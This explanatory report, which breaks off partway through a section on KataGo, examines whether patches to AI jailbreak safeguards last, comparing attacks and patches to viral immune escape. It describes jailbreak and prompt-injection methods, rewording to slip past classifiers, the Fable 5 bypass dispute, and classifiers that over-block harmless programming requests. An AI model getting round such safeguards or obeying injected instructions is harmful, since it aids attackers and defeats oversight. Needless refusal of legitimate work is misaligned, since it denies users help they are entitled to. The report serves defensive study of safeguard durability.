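# Do patches to AI safeguards last, or do they select for new attacks?

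## Background on jailbreaks, patches and immune escape

Companies that offer AI models to the public add safeguards to stop the models from giving harmful help, such as working code for a cyberattack, or taking harmful actions of their own. People regularly find ways around these safeguards. The developer then usually makes a patch, which is a change to the model or its filters that stops the reported technique from working. A patch may end the problem, or it may only push attackers towards a slightly different technique that it doesn't cover, so the developer needs another patch, and then another.

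Biologists have long studied a similar problem. A vaccine prepares the body for particular forms of a virus, but viruses change. Influenza changes so quickly that manufacturers regularly revise its vaccine, while the measles vaccine has worked for more than sixty years. The comparison with AI is useful mainly because biologists know a good deal about why influenza escapes its vaccine and measles does not.

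### How developers protect a deployed model

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. That first stage of training does not teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers add a second stage, fine-tuning, which uses much smaller sets of chosen examples. It includes refusal training, which pairs forbidden requests with suitable refusals. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025, first presented in 2024), Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues argue that adding safety at this later stage leaves gaps, because a model can act on far more inputs than fine-tuning can cover.

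Adversarial training is meant to close some of those gaps by including attacks in the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that produces attacks the main model learns to withstand. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

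Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that screen requests to the main model and its answers, and block the harmful ones. They sometimes miss harmful content and sometimes block harmless content. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company handles these errors for Claude Fable 5, a model whose underlying abilities include finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Widening the margin catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests (false positives).

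Developers also watch accounts over time. OpenAI looks for misuse after the fact and acts against the people behind it. For accounts it rates as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests and the monitoring covers more than one conversation. Both companies use more than one layer of defense, so a classifier may still catch an attacker who gets past the model's refusal, or the attacker may later lose the account.

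### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak draws out one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most, because serious harm tends to take many steps and an attacker needs help with all of them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies defines a universal jailbreak chiefly as one that lets someone carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, rather than just get it to write one offensive sentence.

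In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Many models now work as agents that read email, open web pages and operate other software for a user. An attacker hides instructions in what the agent reads, and the model may follow them against the user's wishes. (OpenAI also applies the term to users who try to override a developer's instructions directly.) Williams-King and colleagues trace the weakness to the design of language models, which receive instructions and input as one run of text with no strict boundary between them.

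An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on retries. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 selected prompt injections, and OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker would still sometimes succeed.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. The company trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests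 more often during routine coding. Like the usual figures for patches, the 99% measures performance against the reported technique, not against reworked versions of it.

### Antibodies, epitopes and escape

When a virus enters the body, white blood cells called B cells produce antibodies, proteins that bind to it. Each antibody fits one small part of the pathogen, called an epitope. Binding can keep a virus from entering cells or mark it for destruction. The body normally makes many different antibodies against the same target. Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, cite a finding that healthy people had roughly 100 distinct antibodies against the tetanus vaccine after a booster dose.

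Once the infection is over, some of the cells that recognised it survive for years. This immune memory makes the response to a second encounter much faster. A vaccine creates this memory without causing the disease.

The memory is specific, however. Viruses make copying errors as they multiply, and an error that alters an epitope can make the antibody bind less well. Most such errors don't help the virus, but occasionally one lets it infect people who were immune to earlier forms. This is called immune escape, and the changed virus is called an escape variant. Biologists call the gradual build-up of such small changes antigenic drift.

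Seasonal influenza is the standard example of repeated immune escape. It drifts fast enough that the same person can catch it many times in a lifetime, and health authorities have to choose new vaccine strains from forecasts of what will circulate. Kennedy and Read point out that influenza would drift even if nobody vaccinated, because immunity from ordinary infection already favours changed strains. A new strain that follows a new vaccine therefore did not necessarily arise because of it. Similarly, a new jailbreak that appears a month after a patch was not necessarily caused by the patch.

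The measles vaccines in use today, by contrast, descend largely from a virus isolated in 1954. They still protect against the measles now in circulation, in large part because the virus would have to change several epitopes at once, and still function, to escape them. Influenza is the unusual case among diseases with vaccines. Kennedy and Read find that resistance to drugs usually appears soon after a drug is introduced, whereas resistance to vaccines is rare and tends to take longer to appear.

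### Matching the two sides

The comparison treats an attack technique as a strain and a safeguard as immunity. The table lists the main correspondences and where each is inexact.

| Infectious disease | AI safeguards | Where the likeness is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Strain of a pathogen | Attack technique | People design techniques on purpose; mutations arise blindly |
| Epitope | Feature of an attack that a safeguard responds to | Developers often cannot tell which feature a trained model responds to |
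| Immunity | Safeguard | Antibodies differ from person to person; most users of a model face the same safeguards |
| Vaccine update | Patch | A company can patch a model on its own servers for everyone at once; vaccination proceeds person by person |
| Escape variant | Changed attack that gets past a patch | An attacker can drop the old technique and start afresh; a virus can only modify what it has |
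| Transmission | Sharing of techniques among attackers | An attacker can keep a technique secret; a virus that does not spread dies out |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the influenza comparison. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay in a personal newsletter, argues that attackers may hold back strong techniques until more capable models make them worth using. The essay presents an argument rather than measurements. If it is right, the jailbreaks that developers see and patch are a weaker sample than the full set that exists, a problem with no exact equivalent in influenza surveillance.

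Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with four components: how many distinct tasks the same technique works on, how easily an attacker could obtain it, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack. The first two resemble the range of hosts a pathogen can infect and how easily it spreads.

### Earlier versions of the comparison

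In the 1990s, computer scientists borrowed from immunology to build "artificial immune systems", which detected network intruders by learning to tell a system's normal activity from foreign activity. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) names that work as a forerunner and takes the analogy further.

AgentAntibody is a defence against prompt injection. It describes each passage that could steer an agent by three features: what the passage is meant to make the agent do, how it presents that aim (as a claim of authority, for example), and how it relates to the user's task. The paper calls this description an "epitope". When a user reports that an attack got through, the system stores a new "antibody", which is a record of the attack's structure, without names, addresses and other specifics, and a response to use when a later passage matches it. The system can also start with a "vaccine",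 a small set of records that volunteers wrote without having seen the test attacks.

When the store started empty, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35.0% over the first five attacks to 6.1% over the first 80. These are running totals, so they imply that only about three of the last 75 attacks succeeded. By then the store held an average of 2.44 records, so a few descriptions covered many attacks. This is encouraging evidence that a defence can generalise beyond the specific attacks it has seen. However, blocking other attacks from a benchmark is easier than blocking an attacker who studies the stored records and works around them.

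Two earlier systems work more like a simple memory of past attacks. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) likens a jailbreak to a pathogen. Each time its detector catches one, the system pairs the prompt with a refusal and trains the model on the growing collection. In *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) store the patterns of activity that past attacks produced inside the model and compare new requests with them. They report 98% detection accuracy in the abstract but an average of 85% in the introduction, so it is hard to say how well the method works.

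Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R2AI*, use immunity as a model for AI safety as a whole. They want safeguards to develop alongside a model's capabilities through constant exposure to simulated and real attacks, much as immune systems evolved alongside pathogens. They note that the comparison is limited because a biological system can tolerate individual failures, whereas a single failure of a very advanced AI could be irreversible. The metaphor also appears in policy writing. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) calls for a "robust digital immune system" in its headline.

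In a separate line of work, Williams-King and colleagues draw six analogies between AI safety and computer security. They compare the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws the defender does not yet know about. They also compare prompt injection to attacks in which a program treats an intruder's data as commands. In their account, developers patch jailbreaks with "bandaids" that block the specific attack but not similar ones. They predict that attackers will keep winning until defences rest on better principles, such as a strict separation of instructions from data, or formal proofs of safety.

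The paper cites two discouraging precedents. Decades of work on one family of software flaws produced no lasting defence except moving to programming languages that rule the flaws out. Some 9,000 papers on images altered to fool image classifiers produced no satisfactory long-term defence. But the paper is mainly about fine-tuning in models from 2024 and earlier, and its prediction applies less directly to a system that also has classifiers and account monitoring.

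### The arms-race argument

Behind both lines of writing is an argument that patches cannot last. It has five premises:

1. Many attack variants exist, or attackers can make them.
2. A patch stops the attacks that prompted it and little else.
3. Blocked attackers keep searching and can tell when they succeed.
4. A variant that gets through still does what the attacker wants.
5. Working variants appear and spread faster than defenders respond.

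If all five premises hold, a patch protects only until attackers find the next variant. Lasting protection therefore requires at least one premise to fail, but that may not be enough. A premise can fail for most attackers and still hold for a few who are skilled and well funded, and a few attackers are enough to cause some kinds of harm.

The supply of variants has the most formal support. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. The proof adapts the reasoning of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of mathematical rules of a certain kind leaves some truths unprovable. It doesn't provide a method for finding a prompt that gets through, or limit how long the search might take. Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for exploits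 and updating guardrails until finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have. The arms-race argument also requires that attackers can find these variants in practice.

*Rapid Response* (2024) set up a direct test of Premise 2. It gave a defence a few successful examples of an attack, then measured how often new attempts succeeded, including altered versions that imitate attackers adapting to the defence. Similarly, half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra come from an attacker that supplied no training data. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on these tests, which counts against the strongest form of the premise.

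Human attackers differ from viruses most in their persistence. Viruses don't need information about whether they have escaped, because the variants that escape are the ones that multiply, while an attacker has to see a result and judge it. Davies reports that testers eventually found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but that the time they needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. This 42-fold increase will put off some attackers but not others.

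A bypass can also be of little use. When Anthropic examined the Amazon technique, it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing by using Fable 5. On its severity scale, Anthropic gives the lowest rating to jailbreaks that add nothing to what existing tools can do, however easy they are to find or use.

The record on patching speed is mixed. Williams-King and colleagues note that one short phrase could override developers' instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. They say attackers have the advantage because a new prompt takes minutes to write, while a new defence takes research and retraining. In June 2026, Anthropic took 18 days to go from the export order to a patched and approved model, and Fable 5 was unavailable to all users throughout.

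## What durable protection means and how it is measured

Durability here means how long a safeguard keeps stopping a given range of attacks, against attackers who put in a given amount of effort. The range matters most. A patch might stop only the reported technique, with the same prompts or trivially different ones. It might also stop close variants, which keep the idea behind the attack but change its wording, language or format. Or it might stop new families of attack, which rest on a different idea. A patch can stop the reported technique for good and do nothing against a new family, so calling a patch durable means little without specifying which attacks it stops.

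The effort an attack takes matters because developers don't expect any safeguard to be unbreakable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) suggests that no company can currently build a model that resists every jailbreak, and that people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Anthropic wants any jailbreak that takes little effort to be narrow, and any universal one to take a great deal. It also wants to detect and shut down the attacks that succeed, which is partly why it keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days. By this standard, a safeguard that increases the work an attack requires from ten minutes to a month of expert time is a success, even though it can still be broken.

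Protection can also end without any change in the attack. Vaccine researchers distinguish escape, in which the pathogen changes, from waning, in which immunity fades although the pathogen stays the same. AI safeguards can also wane, for example when a developer loosens a classifier that blocks too many harmless requests or releases a new model that lacks an old patch. An old technique then works again.

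### Success rates

Developers most often report an attack success rate from a fixed test, which is the share of attacks on a preset list that get past the safeguards. Such tests are cheap to run, and they allow fair comparisons between models because every model faces the same attacks. OpenAI's refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra come from a fixed test. They are good evidence that Astra resists the listed attacks better than its predecessor did, but much weaker evidence about future attacks, because real attackers drop whatever fails and build on whatever works. A model can also do well on a fixed test because its developer trained it on very similar attacks.

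An adaptive test lets the attacker, a person or a program, see how the defence responds and adjust. This is closer to what happens after a patch. Published defences that did well on fixed lists of attacks have often done much worse under adaptive attack. But the result depends on the attacker's skill and budget. A low success rate may mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker was weak, and tests with different attackers are hard to compare.

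An attack's success rate should also be reported with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 14% for 15 attempts and 63% for 100. Real attempts aren't independent. A prompt that fails once will often keep failing, and a developer may close the account after a few blocked requests, so the formula probably overstates the risk in many cases. Even so, a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts may soon fail against someone who can keep trying.

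### Expert hours

The time skilled people need to break a system is a closer measure of its durability. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Its testers act as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak. To count, the technique must reliably extract forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

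The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, explains the rise from ten minutes to seven hours, which the institute puts at about 40-fold. It compares tests of two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. On the earlier system, an expert only had to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required the expert to develop a new technique. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well, and the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

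This is a real improvement, but the figure compares two models and does not record how long any patch held. The UK government described it as an increase "between model generations", while the institute's report refers only to two leading systems, which may come from different companies. The two times also measure somewhat different work. Ten minutes was enough to look up and apply a known attack that the developer had failed to block, whereas inventing a new one took seven hours. Nobody reported how long it would have taken to invent a new attack on the earlier system. Some of the 40-fold difference may therefore come from the later developer having blocked publicly known attacks, which is worth doing but does not make a system 40 times more resistant to new ones.

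Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works at the institute, reports that breaking the safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also finds open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Durability hardly applies to open-weight models, because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host.

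Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' general ability with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money companies spend on defence.

Counting the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak doesn't capture how widely it is used afterward. Once one expert has spent seven hours finding it, others can copy it in minutes, and a great many people could use it before the developer notices. The institute also cautions that a compliant answer isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be wrong or useless to a novice. Counting hours further assumes that people do the searching, but in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated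 technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools become common, the cost of computing may be a more useful measure for developers than expert hours.

Anthropic has since reported thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the release. The attackers were the company's own teams, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak. The total is much larger than the earlier figure, but the two are not comparable.

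If testers search for a universal jailbreak and find none, their result gives only a lower bound on the effort needed to find one. The "rule of three" is a rough statistical guide for such cases. If an event has not occurred in *N* hours, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in *N* hours, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Finding nothing in 3,000 hours would therefore be compatible with one universal jailbreak for every 1,000 hours of similar effort, and a popular model could attract that much effort soon after its release.

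Fable 5 had also been available to customers for only three days in June before Anthropic suspended it. When the company repeated on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, most outsiders had barely had a chance to look for one. Thousands of hours of expert testing are far better than none, but they can't replace months of use by people the developer didn't choose.

### Severity

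Some successful attacks matter far more than others, but success rates and expert hours don't measure this difference. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), that scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it rates | Scores high when | Scores low or zero when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | The output matches a specialist's work or greatly speeds up specialists | Existing tools can do the same |
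| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | It works on many | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

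Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse. Capability gain is higher if the output would help even an expert hacker, while ease of weaponization depends on how much expertise in using language models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak could be simple to use and still produce nothing that a competent hacker doesn't already have.

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposed one exceptionally dangerous flaw, or if the developer had no prospect of a quick fix. The draft considers how long a weakness will stay open only in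 the second case. The scale is mainly a guide to which jailbreaks to fix first, and a low rating is not evidence that the fix will hold.

A jailbreak's rating can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, which came to light in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. A jailbreak that led a model to the same flaw today would rate zero, because every security scanner already detects it.

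A safeguard on a dangerous ability may only need to last until attackers can get the same help elsewhere, because it then loses much of its value. The UK AI Security Institute calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare for an ability they know is coming.

For cyberattacks, the buffer may be short. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If a similar lag holds for the newest models, a cyber safeguard that lasts about half a year has provided most of the protection it can. This reasoning applies better to software, which defenders can repair in the meantime, than to biological weapons, for which there may be no equivalent repair.

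### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 is hard to assess with these measures because people disagreed about whether the reported bypass mattered. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 and differs mainly in having stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of security partners, and says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

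Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, help attackers far more than they help defenders. High-risk dual use covers legitimate security work that criminals also do, such as writing exploits. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other widely available models can also find. Benign use includes debugging and fixing simple flaws. The classifiers are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, and these extra blocks make up the safety margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

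The margin gives some protection against attacks that nobody has seen yet. If an attacker rewords a request just enough to get past the classifier, the request will often fall in the margin, where the model's help is unlikely to do harm. Getting help with something clearly dangerous takes a bigger change. A wide margin should therefore work against many close variants of an attack at once, while a patch for one reported technique may not. The margin should help less against a new family of attacks that completely hides the nature of the request from the classifier.

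### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic says the technique that Amazon's researchers found falls within this margin. In its 12 June statement, the company described the technique as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, and all eight could. On the company's draft scale, such a bypass would rate CJS-0.

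The US government evidently took a more serious view but has explained it less. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, wrote that Amazon's report reportedly described a way to reach Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and that the White House worried about China gaining access.

Some security specialists thought it was a mistake to call the prompts a bypass. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an argument that the prompts worked because they were the kind of request defenders make every day. On that view, Anthropic could not block them without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Willison added that officials who had heard for months about models that "craft cyber attacks" now seemed ready to ban any model that helps people secure their code.

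The published evidence better supports Anthropic's position on the outputs in Amazon's report, because an attacker probably gains little from a result that eight other models can reproduce. But this comparison covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers happened to find. The government had more reason to ask whether the same prompts, applied to harder code, would produce findings that only a model of Mythos's class could make. Anthropic states that the reported technique exposed no such abilities, but it describes no test on harder code.

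### What the 99% figure covers

The patch was a single safety filter tuned to block one technique, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that they considered both versions extremely strong. This offers some reassurance about the safeguards as a whole and implies that CAISI did not see the original bypass as a sign of general weakness.

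The model's return on 1 July depended on commitments from Anthropic as well as on the filter. In *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the company agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". The lifting of the controls was thus partly a political settlement, so it does not prove that the patch was durable.

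Anthropic's figure of over 99% comes from a single point in time, soon after the company trained a classifier to block exactly the reported behaviour. It does not cover reworded versions, other routes to the same behaviour, or attackers who have studied the new classifier. It therefore shows only that the patch worked against the narrowest range of attacks on the day of release. The remaining fraction of a per cent may matter little, since Anthropic says the information the model might still give isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

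A bigger gap is that Anthropic acknowledged a rise in false positives but gave no rate to set beside the 99% figure. A classifier that blocked every request about code would stop the Amazon technique 100% of the time. To judge the patch, an outsider would need to know how much of the 99% came from recognising the technique and how much from refusing more requests that resemble it. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

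Users noticed the difference quickly. On 4 July, *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* ("They expected a breakthrough and got censorship"; Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reported that the updated model was blocking even programmers' requests that posed no real threat. This roughly matches the prediction in the argument Willison quoted.

Anthropic promised to refine the classifier so that it blocks fewer legitimate requests, and later narrowed the model's biology classifier. Such changes are reasonable, but each one could make an old technique work again. The 99% figure applies only to the 30 June classifier, so a looser version would need a new test.

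### Later claims about Claude's safeguards

Two researchers have said publicly that Claude's safeguards failed in other ways. Neither case is settled, and in both, whether the safeguards failed depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

Within days of Fable 5's launch in June, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had "liberated" the model and published screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and other sensitive topics. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, which in its view must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models and leaves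 the separate classifiers in place. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

Anthropic's definition is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it lets the company judge its own safeguards, because Anthropic decides how much help counts as meaningful. The UK institute's criterion, which compares the answers with those of a model without safeguards, is easier for an outsider to apply. The same safeguard could last for months under one definition and only days under the other.

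The other claim is about a patch that may not have lasted. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report of 5 December, a researcher had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. The news aggregator AInauten identifies him as Dave Kuszmar in its summary of his article for IEEE Spectrum. He reported both Claude jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before the company's stock market listing, he retried one of them, called Inception, and says that exactly the same prompts still worked. He also says that Anthropic did not answer his emails.

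The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) had already publicly described Inception as a weakness affecting a number of AI services. The cyber classifiers that Anthropic patched in June also don't cover the forbidden topics in Kuszmar's examples, which include drugs and improvised weapons. His claim therefore doesn't contradict the 99% figure.

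If Kuszmar is right, a technique that had been public for about a year and a half worked unchanged after Anthropic had recorded it as fixed, which is a more basic failure than an attacker finding a new variant. Either the original fix never fully worked, or it worked and was lost in a later model or update. Only the second would be waning in the sense used for vaccines. Anthropic could tell the two apart by running the reported prompts on the model it patched and on each version released since.

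## When repeated attack and defence is an arms race

Writers on AI security often describe jailbreaks and patches as an arms race, and older research partly supports this. *Position* (2025) recounts a long cycle in work on image classifiers. Adversarial training blocked attacks that altered an image in a single step, attackers switched to several steps, a new defence countered those, and attackers then got past that defence too. But processes other than an arms race produce a very similar record of attacks and patches, and they have different implications for whether attackers will always have another variant (Premise 1) and whether attackers will keep looking for one (Premise 3).

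### Do jailbreaks evolve by selection?

Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. It does not require genes, so prompts that people copy from one another could also undergo natural selection.

The data on this are old. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and various websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Models then were much easier to break than current ones, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the study is still useful for understanding how people copy and alter techniques.

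The prompts clearly meet the first two conditions. Shen and colleagues grouped them by similar wording and found 131 families, whose members reuse one another's phrases. The earliest large family appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. A family usually reached websites 23 days after it appeared on Reddit or Discord.

The third condition is more doubtful. About 91% of families had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families reached two sources on average and lasted 42 days, while the large ones reached seven sources and lasted 208 days. But this is selection only if the large families spread because they worked better, and on GPT-3.5 their prompts succeeded only slightly more often, 68.5% of the time on average compared with 64.4% for a sample from the smaller families. A gap of four points can hardly explain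 a fivefold difference in lifespan, so luck and a popular place to post may have mattered more. GPT-3.5 also answered 41% of the forbidden questions with no jailbreak at all, so in early 2023 there was little selection pressure for more effective prompts.

The jailbreak prompts in the data grew longer over the year, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released updated models. This looks like escalation, but Shen and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a prompt's length and its success.

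The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 put real pressure on attacks. The large families' average success rate fell from 67% on the June version to 10%, and the smaller families' from 61% to 16%. Light rewording then raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%, and it usually took fewer than ten attempts to improve on a blocked prompt. Working variants were therefore easy to find, as Premise 1 requires. The data end a month after that version, too soon to show which variants took over.

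Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The most active of those 28 moved its prompts to newer models as they came out. Premise 3 seems to describe a small minority of attackers, though everyone else can copy what this minority finds. Some of this copying is hard to see. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post prompts publicly, and their family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

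Attackers can plan, which is an obvious objection to the biological comparison. Unlike a virus, a person who reads a refusal can guess what triggered it and change that part. AI attackers can also do this. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents repeatedly revised attacks and defences for simulated robots. When the defending agent set limits on suspicious readings, later attacks stayed just inside them. With a humanoid robot, the defences saved only 11 of 90 missions that the same attacks disrupted without them. An attacker who plans can improve a technique without competition between variants, so jailbreaks can get better even where the third condition isn't met.

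### Three patterns that look alike

Suppose attackers get past a safeguard, the developer patches it, and this repeats every few months for years. At least three processes could produce this pattern.

In a *directional arms race*, both sides accumulate improvements. Each new safeguard stops the earlier attacks as well as the latest one, and each new attack beats the earlier safeguards.

In *fluctuating selection*, a defender gains protection against current attacks but loses it against older ones, which then return. This happens in nature when resistance to a strain otherwise reduces a host's fitness, and hosts lose the resistance once the strain has become rare. An AI developer would do the equivalent by tuning a safeguard to current attacks in a way that weakens it against older ones.

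In *discovery*, the weaknesses were there from the start and attackers find them one at a time. Patches affect the attacks only by forcing attackers to look elsewhere.

A developer can mostly ignore old attacks in an arms race, but has to keep testing for them under fluctuating selection. Discovery is the most hopeful case because attackers could eventually run out of weaknesses to find.

Old attacks return more easily in AI than in nature. Unlike a virus that has stopped spreading, a failed jailbreak can stay on a website for years, and anyone can try it on the next model. Dave Kuszmar reported that a publicly known jailbreak worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked it as resolved. If he is right, this is an example of how easily an old attack can return.

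A change in which attacks are popular is not enough to establish fluctuating selection. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), different jailbreaks dominate the daily samples at different times, but those samples are simulated on the assumption that users pick prompts according to the votes each prompt received on a jailbreak website. The result reflects changes in popularity on that site and doesn't show that blocked prompts started working again.

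### The time-shift test

Biologists tell these patterns apart with a time-shift test, which sets each side against opponents from its past and its future. Many of these tests use bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers grow the two together for hundreds of generations and freeze samples along the way. They then expose bacteria from one date to phages from earlier and later dates.

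In 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey found that bacteria were most resistant to phages from their past and least resistant to phages from their future, as expected in an arms race. In 2011, Alex Hall and colleagues reported that such an arms race can eventually give way to fluctuating selection, probably because resisting every phage at once increasingly reduces the bacteria's fitness.

The same test would work for AI safeguards:

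| Pattern | Old attacks on the current safeguard | New attacks on old safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Directional arms race | Mostly fail | Mostly succeed |
| Fluctuating selection | Some work again | Mixed, with no steady trend |
| Discovery | Fail if patched | Succeed, even on the original |

An arms race and discovery would produce nearly the same results on this test, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as whether a system that never took part in the contest has the same weakness.

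Most studies of language models have filled in only part of this table. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) tested successive versions of one family of jailbreaks on ChatGPT. Later versions did better, and the latest succeeded in all 200 attempts. The paper attributes this to OpenAI having blocked the older ones. But it did not test the later versions on older models, so we can't tell whether they were stronger attacks or just ones that OpenAI hadn't blocked yet. Shen and colleagues tested the same prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, but did not track how new attacks from each month or year did against each version. A developer that keeps its old models and a dated record of attacks could run the full test.

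### The attacks on KataGo

The clearest AI evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, is far stronger than any human. It uses a neural network to suggest moves, then searches ahead. The amount of searching before each move is measured in "visits", and more visits make KataGo stronger.

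In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, called an adversary, purely to beat KataGo. Amateurs can beat the adversary, but its first version won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind.

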